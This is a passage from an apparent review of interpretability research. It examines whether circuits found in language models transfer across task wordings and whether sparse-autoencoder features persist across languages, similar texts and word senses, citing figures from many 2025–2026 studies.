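- Entity binding (17 variants), in which the model has to remember what belongs where. For example, a prompt places the medicine in box D and the rose in box C, and the model has to complete a sentence about what box D contains. The variants changed the number of items, the position of the item in question, the punctuation or the labels on the boxes.
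- Addition (5 variants), with two or three numbers, or with the sum written as a question.
- Sequence completion (3 variants), in which the model continues a repeated list of names. This is the task that induction heads perform.

For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. Llama has about a million connections, too many to patch one at a time, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. They averaged the estimates over the prompts and kept the top 5 per cent of connections.

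They then tested each circuit on variants of the same task that differed in one respect. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, its shortfall on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) ,$$

where $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for $j$. Transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts and measuring how much the faithfulness of a single circuit varied. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. A pair of variants could transfer both ways, one way or neither way.

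| Task | Pairs | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The results include GPT-2 only on the indirect object and sequence completion tasks, and include addition only for Llama. They leave out other combinations where the model did the task too poorly or split the numbers into several tokens. Entity binding makes up three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

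Sequence completion was the only task in which every pair transferred both ways. This fits the derivation from the weights, which implies that an induction head should work on any tokens. But the nine pairs come from just three variants, tested on three models, and the variants differed only in how much earlier context the model had to match. Rai and colleagues did not try other kinds of words or layouts.

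One of the largest failures to transfer came from entity binding in Qwen, with eight items in the list. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-item questions scored 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on first-item questions, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-item circuit scored 1.22 on first-item questions, so there was no shortfall in that direction. One-way transfer like this could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two different mechanisms share some parts.

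Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed both ways as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each of the three models, switch from names to "Person X" and "Person Y". Three others compare questions about the eighth item with questions about an earlier one.

The counts don't reflect the size of the shortfalls, because the criterion tests only whether a shortfall is detectable. No addition circuit fell more than about 3 points short, but two of the five pairs still count as one-way because the noise floors for addition were as low as 1.3 points. The noise floor also accounts only for variation in the test prompts. A second search on new prompts from the same variant would find a somewhat different circuit, and that difference may explain some of the small failures.

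Successful transfers have the opposite problem, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low, not if it is too high. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit found on lists of two scored 1.11. The first circuit counts as transferring even though it exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer almost twofold. Results from Nainani and colleagues show that such a high score can come from how researchers disable the rest of the model.

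### Two mechanisms behind one good score

High faithfulness on a varied set of prompts does not show that the model processes them all the same way. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama using equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts. The table shows faithfulness on each task.

| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
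| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for it. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both specialised circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The search had therefore mostly joined two circuits, which could not have been seen from the faithfulness scores.

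The same thing happened in all ten combinations of task and model that they tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with a cruder method of estimating effects. The risk is therefore common but not inevitable. A circuit found on many wordings of one task could also be a mixture of this kind.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They recorded which connections mattered for each prompt and clustered prompts with similar patterns. When they mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, the clusters largely separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. For four of these pairs, the circuits found on the clusters also clearly explained different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups, so the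 method detects only the clearest differences.

### The same heads with different signals

Two circuits can contain the same head even though different information determines where it attends in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that traces this information on a single prompt.

A singular value decomposition splits a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, so that the score for attention from position $t$ to position $s$ is

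$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(u_k^\top x_t)(v_k^\top x_s) .$$

Each term pairs a direction the head responds to at the current position with one it responds to at the earlier position. A signal is the part of an earlier head's or MLP's output that lies along one of these directions. ACC++ removes signals, starting with those it estimates to be most influential, until the head's attention falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that produced those signals.

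Franco and colleagues traced indirect-object prompts in 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order, and clustered the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, they clustered mainly by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, neither name order nor wording clearly separated them.

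In GPT-2, name-mover head 9.9 belongs to the circuit for both name orders, but the signals it receives at the final position point in partly opposite directions. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is the second name, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses this signal to locate that name. When the answer is the first name, this signal would not help, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

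The labels are only suggestions, because a language model wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong. In the researchers' own test, 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 had a label that fitted better than chance, but only 31 per cent did in Gemma. The difference between the signals does not depend on the labels.

They also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced its circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so some signals were common to all the languages and others were specific to one. Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated with their syntactic distance ($r = 0.83$), but four languages give only six pairs. The prompts also used names typical of each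 language, so differences in vocabulary may account for part of the separation between languages.

These traces show which signals a head uses on each prompt, but not whether a signal from one template would work in another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a test of this on subject-verb agreement, the choice between "the key is" and "the keys are". The researchers copied the circuit's activations from one template into another and measured how well the copied activations controlled the verb. For most templates, this worked about as well as copying between prompts with the same template. The exception was the simplest template, where activations copied in from other templates worked but activations copied out to them did not. Different signals may therefore be interchangeable in some cases, and comparing them without swapping them would then overestimate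 how much the mechanism had changed.

### Variation caused by the search itself

Two searches can also produce different circuits when the model has done nothing different. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as a problem of estimating averages. A connection's importance on one prompt depends on that prompt and on the altered prompt that supplies the replacement activation. What researchers want is the average over all such pairs,

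$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(e, x, x')\,] ,$$

where $S$ is the effect of patching connection $e$ on prompt $x$ with its activation from $x'$. They have only a sample of prompts, and they then keep the connections above a cut-off, so a small error near the cut-off changes which ones get in. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects for GPT-2 Small on indirect-object prompts and found that they varied widely from prompt to prompt. Approximations such as EAP-IG added further error.

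A circuit can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with another method, relevance patching, on six tasks and five models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

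Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the instability to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method moves the input gradually from the altered prompt to the original, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the connection's activation. Suppose the activation changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The connection's true contribution is

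$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac23 ,$$

but EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9. It would therefore rank this connection above one that contributes exactly 1. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change at each step, as in the sum above, and gets the order right. When they repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more. They were not consistently more faithful.

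Circuits still differed between templates with the improved method. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts with different templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Noise in the search would not produce groups that match the templates, so this grouping is better evidence of a real difference in the model than low overlap alone.

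A circuit found on one prompt can reverse its intended effect on a new sentence pattern rather than just lose it, though the evidence here is a single example. Wu and colleagues applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent", which should continue with a singular verb. In the full model, the right verb forms were more probable than the wrong ones by 0.12. With the other prompt's circuit, they were less probable by 0.22.

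A circuit can get a very bad faithfulness score on a single prompt even when it behaves much like the full model. If the full model's preference changes by only 0.01 between the altered and the original prompt, and the circuit's changes by 0.05, the faithfulness is 5 even though the changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores typically came from prompts on which the full model showed hardly any preference. Rai and colleagues had to exclude one pair of variants because the denominator of the faithfulness formula was close to zero.

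### What counts as the same circuit

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing different parts of the model. Nainani and colleagues compared heads and found complete reuse. Rai and colleagues compared connections and found partial overlap, and Franco and colleagues found that the same heads received different signals. When Franco and colleagues analysed one set of prompts in all three ways, templates were easier to tell apart by connections than by components, and easiest by signals. Li and Subramani compared different prompts for the same task and found an even larger difference between levels of analysis. In a typical prompt's circuit, 88.6 per cent of the heads and MLPs belonged to a core shared by at least half of the prompts. When they built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the figure was 3.9 per cent.

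High reuse of heads and MLPs across wordings is weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless other tasks use them less. In Li and Subramani's experiments, disabling another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own. With EAP-IG, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. The circuits shared many MLPs, which seem to be important for nearly every task. Disabling a circuit of neurons harmed its own task much more than others, but few of those neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

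The size of the circuits matters too, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a fraction $p$ of all connections, their expected Jaccard index is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p} .$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.026 for circuits with 5 per cent of the connections and 0.11 for circuits with 20 per cent. An overlap of 0.45 is therefore far above chance for the circuits that Rai and colleagues studied.

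To get an upper baseline for overlap, as well as the lower one set by chance, Rai and colleagues split the prompts for a single variant in half and searched for a circuit on each half. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap between different variants was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Overlap therefore hardly distinguishes full from partial transfer, and most circuits for different variants were nearly as similar as two circuits for the same variant. Without the upper baseline, an overlap of 0.55 would look like evidence that almost half the mechanism had changed.

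Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that the mechanisms differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalised the circuit search for reusing connections and found several circuits for one task that were all faithful but overlapped little. If a model contains redundant connections, two searches can select different ones. Testing a circuit on the other wording is more informative than counting shared parts, provided that faithfulness scores above 1 count against the circuit, as scores below 1 do.

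The results suggest that models often reuse the same heads when the wording changes, while the connections and signals that control those heads change more. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, for example, the circuit used no new heads when Nainani and colleagues added a second "Mary", but head 9.9 found the answer differently when Franco and colleagues only swapped the names.

### One circuit per task or per template?

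Franco and colleagues treat the circuit for a single prompt as the basic unit and group prompts with similar circuits. Rai and colleagues also want to define a circuit's scope by the prompts that share a mechanism, because people chose the task labels, which may not match the model's mechanisms. A circuit averaged over several mechanisms is hard to interpret and may largely miss a mechanism that the model uses on only a few of the prompts.

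Wu and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of finding circuits. People can express a task in endlessly many ways, so nobody can list a circuit for each. Someone who adjusts a circuit to change a model's behaviour needs the change to hold on wordings they never tested. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and that models should ideally learn one procedure for what people regard as one task. They looked for such a procedure in models trained to have very few non-zero weights, which earlier work had found to use smaller circuits. These models still used different circuits for different templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks.

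The objection is right that success on familiar templates doesn't guarantee success on new ones. But even an unlimited number of templates could share a limited number of circuits. The 30 combinations of wording and name order that Franco and colleagues tested produced two main clusters in GPT-2, and Wu and colleagues' own agreement templates fell into two groups. In such cases, a short list of circuits might cover most wordings. This seems less likely for Gemma, the largest model that Franco and colleagues clustered on the English prompts, because they found no such simple division there.

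Some interventions also work on wordings that researchers did not use to find the circuit. *RESCUE* (2026) located circuits that caused reasoning errors in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then disabled them on rephrased problems. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by 8 to 23 percentage points in Qwen and by 18 to 66 in Llama. The rephrased problems kept the structure of the originals, so this is evidence only about paraphrases, not the wider range of inputs that concerns Wu and colleagues.

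Checking whether a model uses the same circuit on a new wording of a task can help predict failure, but it is not enough to predict success. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums written in numerals with sums written in words. Models that did not engage their numeral circuit on the verbal version almost always failed, while models that did engage it only sometimes succeeded.

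Researchers can rely on a short list of circuits only if they know which one a new prompt will use. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to their clusters, and Wu and colleagues know of no principled way to predict which templates share a circuit, so researchers currently have to test each new wording.

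## Observing features on translations, similar texts and different word senses

Testing a circuit on a new wording requires interventions, but recording which features fire takes only one run of the model on each text. Researchers have therefore compared features across dozens of languages and thousands of texts. Translations provide the best evidence that features persist, because the meaning stays the same while almost every token changes.

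### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure of overlap is again the Jaccard index, the number of features that two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two lists of ten features with five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list appears in the other.

Chance overlap depends on how large the sets are compared with the dictionary. Two random lists of $k$ features from a dictionary of $N$ share $k^2/N$ features on average. For lists of ten from a dictionary of 32,768 features, this is 0.003, so even one shared feature is far above chance. Larger sets, like larger circuits, overlap more by chance. If each text activates 90 per cent of the dictionary, the Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.82.

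*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average index of 0.906 between nine tasks, but only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 features ever fired. If each task activated a random 95 per cent of those 50, the expected index would be 0.90. According to the paper, saturation may have inflated its figure, and baselines with sets of matching size are needed.

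*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) lists the 100 features most associated with slang in each of three languages. At one layer, 9 features appeared on all three lists, more than in any of 10,000 repetitions with the slang and literal labels shuffled. Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic baseline than random lists, because it keeps features that fire on almost everything. The overlap is therefore not due to chance, but 209 of the 250 different features on the lists appeared for only one language.

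### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent grammatical concepts in two models: Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya 23 8B, designed for 23 languages. They used annotated sentences in those languages and trained a separate probe for each combination of language and concept, such as number in French or tense in German. Each probe's input was the residual stream at the middle layer, summed over the tokens of a sentence. They also trained an SAE on that layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

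For each language and concept, they then chose the 32 features with the largest estimated effect on the probe. A probe of this kind computes a weighted sum, so if $w$ is its weight vector, a feature with activation $f_i$ and direction $v_i$ adds

$$f_i \, w^\top v_i$$

to its score. A feature therefore ranks highly if its activation differs between sentences with and without the concept and the probe relies on its direction.

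The overlap between languages reached 50 per cent for some concepts, which means that two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Its number implies a dictionary of at least 22,860 features, so two random lists of 32 would share fewer than 0.05 features on average.

Random lists are a weak comparison here, because different grammatical concepts also share features. On average, two concepts shared 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 per cent, presumably because many words mark both. Some of the overlap between languages may therefore come from features that respond to several aspects of grammar. Overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, which suggests that a model doesn't need training data balanced across languages to develop shared features.

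Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages. This lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features still lowered it to 64 per cent. The effect was consistent across languages. A small group of widely shared features therefore carried most of the information the probes used.

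To test whether Llama itself uses these features, the researchers set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely changed the other two.

The results were less uniform than the overlap might suggest. For some concepts, one feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to adjust the activation strength for each concept and language. They often needed activations far above normal, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the translation.

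*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports the main finding without relying on SAE features. The researchers trained interventions on a grammatical pattern in one language, such as subject-verb agreement in English, and applied them to the same pattern in other languages. These interventions transferred better than controls trained with random labels or on other grammatical patterns.

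### Concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness activated a concept of largeness. Other features then turned that concept into a word in the language of the question. The shared features were mostly in the middle layers, while language-specific ones were more common near the input and output.

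The researchers also replaced individual parts of this process. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features made the model produce a synonym. They could also replace the features for "small" with those for "hot", or the features for one language with those for another. Each replacement worked at a similar strength whatever the language of the prompt. The synonym features, for example, needed about four times their normal activation. These similar effects across languages are better evidence of a shared concept than activation alone.

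According to Anthropic, the proportion of features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of a smaller model. Such comparisons are only fair if the texts are equally long, because the measured overlap between translations rises with text length, according to preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (September 2025).

Some rise in the index could come from text length alone. Suppose we count a feature as present if it fires anywhere in a text, and each token activates a random 1 per cent of the dictionary. Ten tokens would activate about 10 per cent of the features, and two unrelated texts of that length would have an expected index of 0.05. For texts of 100 tokens, the figures would be 63 per cent and 0.46.

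Anthropic's researchers considered two explanations. Features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position in the text or activate weakly because of flaws in the dictionary, might make up most of the overlap. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text, and this representation might be similar in both languages.

To separate the effect of length from other explanations, one experiment compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. First and last sentences have about the same length on average, so length alone should make no difference. Features usually overlapped more between the last sentences than between the first, whereas for unrelated paragraphs they usually overlapped less.

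The second result is particularly hard to explain by position or flaws in the dictionary, since both should also increase the overlap between unrelated sentences. This result makes sense if features become more specific to the subject as the paragraph goes on. A test on isolated sentences may therefore underestimate how much two languages share.

### Where sharing weakens

Qwen (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, released a collection of SAEs called Qwen-Scope and used it to study toxic language. The team took roughly 5,000 labelled examples in each of 13 languages and counted a feature as firing on an example if it was active at any token. They scored each feature $f$ by how much more often it fired on toxic text than on clean text:

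$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean}) .$$

The highest-scoring features already make a usable detector. If the detector flags a text whenever any of a few selected features fires, its F1 score on unseen English text exceeds 0.90. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and its maximum is 1.)

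The team then compared the top ten features for each pair of languages. The lists overlapped most in the middle layers and among European languages, and much less between more distant languages. The dictionaries had about 32,000 and 64,000 features, so random lists would almost never share a feature.

As a stricter test, the researchers selected features using only English examples and applied them unchanged to the other languages. The detector worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The features transferred better in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

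These scores are slightly inflated because Qwen reports the layer that scored best on the test examples for each language. The experiment also doesn't show why the features transfer badly. They may fail to fire on toxic Amharic, they may fire on harmless Amharic, or the model may understand Amharic poorly. Whatever the reason, an English test would not reveal how badly the detector performs in a language distant from English.

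*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds that related languages tend to share more of the features it analyses in Llama 3.2 1B. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages in the study made the model's predictions worse by a similar amount in each language.

How many features two translations share depends as much on the layer as on the language. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the 128 features that are active when a model reads the same problem in two languages. The shared fraction ranges from under 15 per cent to over 60 per cent depending on the model and layer, so a single overlap figure for a model is of little use.

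Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured how sharing changes from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the outputs of MLPs in the same and later layers. For each feature, the researchers counted the text samples on which it fired in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. If $p_l$ is the share of these samples in language $l$, the feature's multilingual score is

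$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l} p_l \log p_l .$$

The score is 1 if the feature fires equally often in all five languages, 0.43 if it fires equally often in only two, and 0 if it fires in only one.

In models with 12 layers, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern appeared whether English made up none, 20 per cent or 90 per cent of the training text, but it did not appear in models with four layers. The low overlap in early layers may be due to the tokenizer, which often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble.

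The model trained without English is also relevant to a longer-running debate about whether the shared representation is really English. Some researchers think it is because they find English words when they decode the middle layers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Readout Prism* that the decoding method can affect this result. They used "lenses", which translate a middle-layer activation into scores for output tokens, and fitted one on English text and another on Chinese text.

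The two lenses often gave different top tokens for the same activations in Qwen3.5 9B, including on 51 per cent of 80 prompts at layer 26. On a question about the capital of the UK, for instance, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the city's Chinese name. Yet on 75 per cent of the prompts, the same feature contributed most to the top token under both lenses. The language of the decoded word is therefore weak evidence about the language of the representation.

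### Do features fire on similar texts?

The passages people read to label a feature can show that a feature for harmful requests fires only on harmful requests, but not that it fires on all of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features fire on all the text that fits their labels, a property they call sensitivity.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten new ones with the same characteristics. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate the feature. The language model saw only the passages, not a label for the feature, so an inaccurate label could not lower the score.

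The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 (6 per cent) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

With only ten passages per feature, the individual scores are imprecise. A feature that fires on 70 per cent of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15 per cent of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. For a feature that fires on 90 per cent of similar texts, the probability is below 0.2 per cent.

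The new passages might also have differed from the originals in a way that the feature correctly detected. To check this, people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate an interpretable feature, and 24 that had activated it, with known activating examples, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 as indistinguishable from the examples, against 83 per cent of the 24, a difference equivalent to one passage in the smaller group. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

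The check supports the general finding, but not every low score. Three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero may have failed because the new passages began with the relevant words. Features can depend on earlier text, and these passages had almost none before those words.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Suppose a model represents mathematics and algebra by two directions $m$ and $a$ of length 1, at right angles to each other. On a text about algebra, the activation contains both. An SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

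$$m + a = 1 \cdot m + 1 \cdot a = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{m + a}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

The first way uses separate features for mathematics and algebra, whose activations add to 2. The second uses one algebra feature whose direction already includes mathematics, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the training objective penalises total activation, so it favours the second. The mathematics feature then fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. This gap comes from the SAE, because the model's activation still contains $m$ in full, and a probe for mathematics could still detect $m$ there.

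Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity declines as SAEs become wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained when they adjusted for how often the features fire, and it appeared in seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid problems that come with greater width. A wider SAE has room for more specific features, so absorption is a plausible cause, but they did not measure how much of the decline it explains.

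These averages leave out a large share of the features. Tian and colleagues kept only features that fired in at least 15 passages in a sample of 2 million tokens. They then shortened each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side, and kept a feature only if at least 90 per cent of the shortened passages still activated it. These rules excluded 51 per cent of features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent in those with a million.

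The exclusion makes sense for this test, since a feature that fails on its own shortened examples cannot be tested fairly on new ones. But it removes rare features and those that need a long context, which may be the least robust. In a separate collection of 112 smaller SAEs, the exclusion raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The 6 per cent figure therefore applies only to common, interpretable features that work with little context.

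### Similar labels, different context dependence

Even a feature that fires reliably may depend on something its label doesn't mention. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared three features in Llama 3.1 8B whose labels all mention coffee:

- "Mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on "coffee" whatever surrounded it, even in a string of nonsense. It also fired on German and Japanese translations of a passage about coffee.
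- "Topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance" responded to nearby words. It fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa".
- "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison".

The first feature is robust to context, and the second depends on context in the way its label suggests. The third feature's label is misleading, because the feature seems to detect places in a sentence where a drink is likely to appear. Someone choosing a feature to monitor mentions of coffee could not tell from the labels that the third feature would miss many of them.

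In another test, Ronge and colleagues took five coffee features from a single layer and wrote ten words or phrases to match each label. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own group, relative to its maximum. Only the feature for cafés and coffee culture did.

Features with the same label can also behave differently. Features in layers 6, 19 and 29 all had the label "references to coffee", but they fired on different parts of the same text and had different effects when the researchers used them for steering. The layer 29 feature responded to the token "coff", so it also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket" instead. The feature's activation and effect were therefore consistent, and only its label was wrong.

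Ronge and colleagues selected these examples by hand and mostly tested short phrases, so the results don't show how common such problems are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern in safety-critical uses.

### Context dependence that separates word senses

A feature whose activation changes with context can be very useful if the change is predictable. He and colleagues, who compared the lenses, also studied how a model distinguishes the senses of a single word. They trained an SAE on the output vectors of the vocabulary instead of on activations. It approximates the output vector of token $v$ as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, so the token's score for an activation $h$ is approximately

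$$h^\top \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i} \, (h^\top d_i) ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average output vector. The weights $z_{v,i}$ are the same in every context, so only the match between $h$ and each direction can change.

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5 2B scored "bug" 20.4 points higher than "insect", and the features that contributed most were related to software defects. In a sentence about insects, insect-related features contributed more to the score for "bug". Different features also contributed to the score for "bridge" depending on whether the text was about structures or computer networks.

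To test whether such differences hold for new sentences, He and colleagues used a standard collection of sentences in which 20 ambiguous words have labelled senses. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions in the training sentences differed most between that sense and the word's other senses. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features contributed most in total. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with each sense weighted equally.

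| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | Distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| All features | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Whole activation | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

The results for Llama cover only the 13 words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. In all three models, a small group of features carried most of the available information about a word's sense. This is consistent with Liu and Han's finding that no single component in GPT-2 separated the two senses of "bank", because several features together can identify a sense even if none of them does so alone.

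The features that make up a group depend on the SAE. When He and colleagues retrained it with different random seeds, tokens associated with one feature were sometimes spread across several. Finding the groups also requires labelled sentences for each word.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, help explain why one feature may not be enough. They studied words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk", and wrote the average representation of word $i$ in class $c$ as

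$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what all uses of the word have in common, and $\beta(c)$ is what all the verbs (or all the nouns) have in common. The last term, $\gamma(i,c)$, is specific to the combination of word and part of speech, such as "walk" as a verb.

If $\gamma$ were zero, a single "verb" direction would describe the difference between noun and verb for every word. In six models, $\gamma$ was close to zero at the input and grew in later layers. After Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction, a probe still distinguished the noun and verb uses of a word with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy in the two largest models (chance is 50 per cent). Part of the change from noun to verb therefore varies from word to word.

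In this test and one on grammatical roles, 56 to 72 per cent of the variation in a token's representation was specific to its context and was not explained by any of these terms. A feature that recurs in every use of a word therefore describes only a limited part of what the model represents at that token.

### The same activation with a different effect

A feature can fire with the same meaning in two contexts and still have different effects. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku (Transformer Circuits Thread), the features for "4 + 5" push the model to answer "9" by default. When a line of code required the value of (4 + 5) × 3, the same features still pushed towards "9", but they also activated a mechanism that used 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answered "27". A record of which features fired would show that the "4 + 5" features were active in both cases, but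 not that they had an additional effect in the second.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looks for features that start a translation in four settings that combine English, Chinese and Japanese in different ways. The researchers found 42 to 83 such features in each setting in Gemma 2, and 45 to 206 in Gemma 3. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four settings. The researchers use recurrence to find candidates, and test separately whether a feature still causes the model to translate when the languages change.

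In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance*, researchers trained SAEs to give similar features to the same problem in different languages. The geometric similarity increased, but features from one language still did not work as replacements for those from another. Similarity therefore doesn't show that a recurring feature has the same effect in each context. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's activation and measure the result in each context. To find out whether it responds to a meaning or only to certain words, they have to change the text, for example by inserting those words where the meaning is absent.

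## Editing inputs and activations to test what a feature stands for

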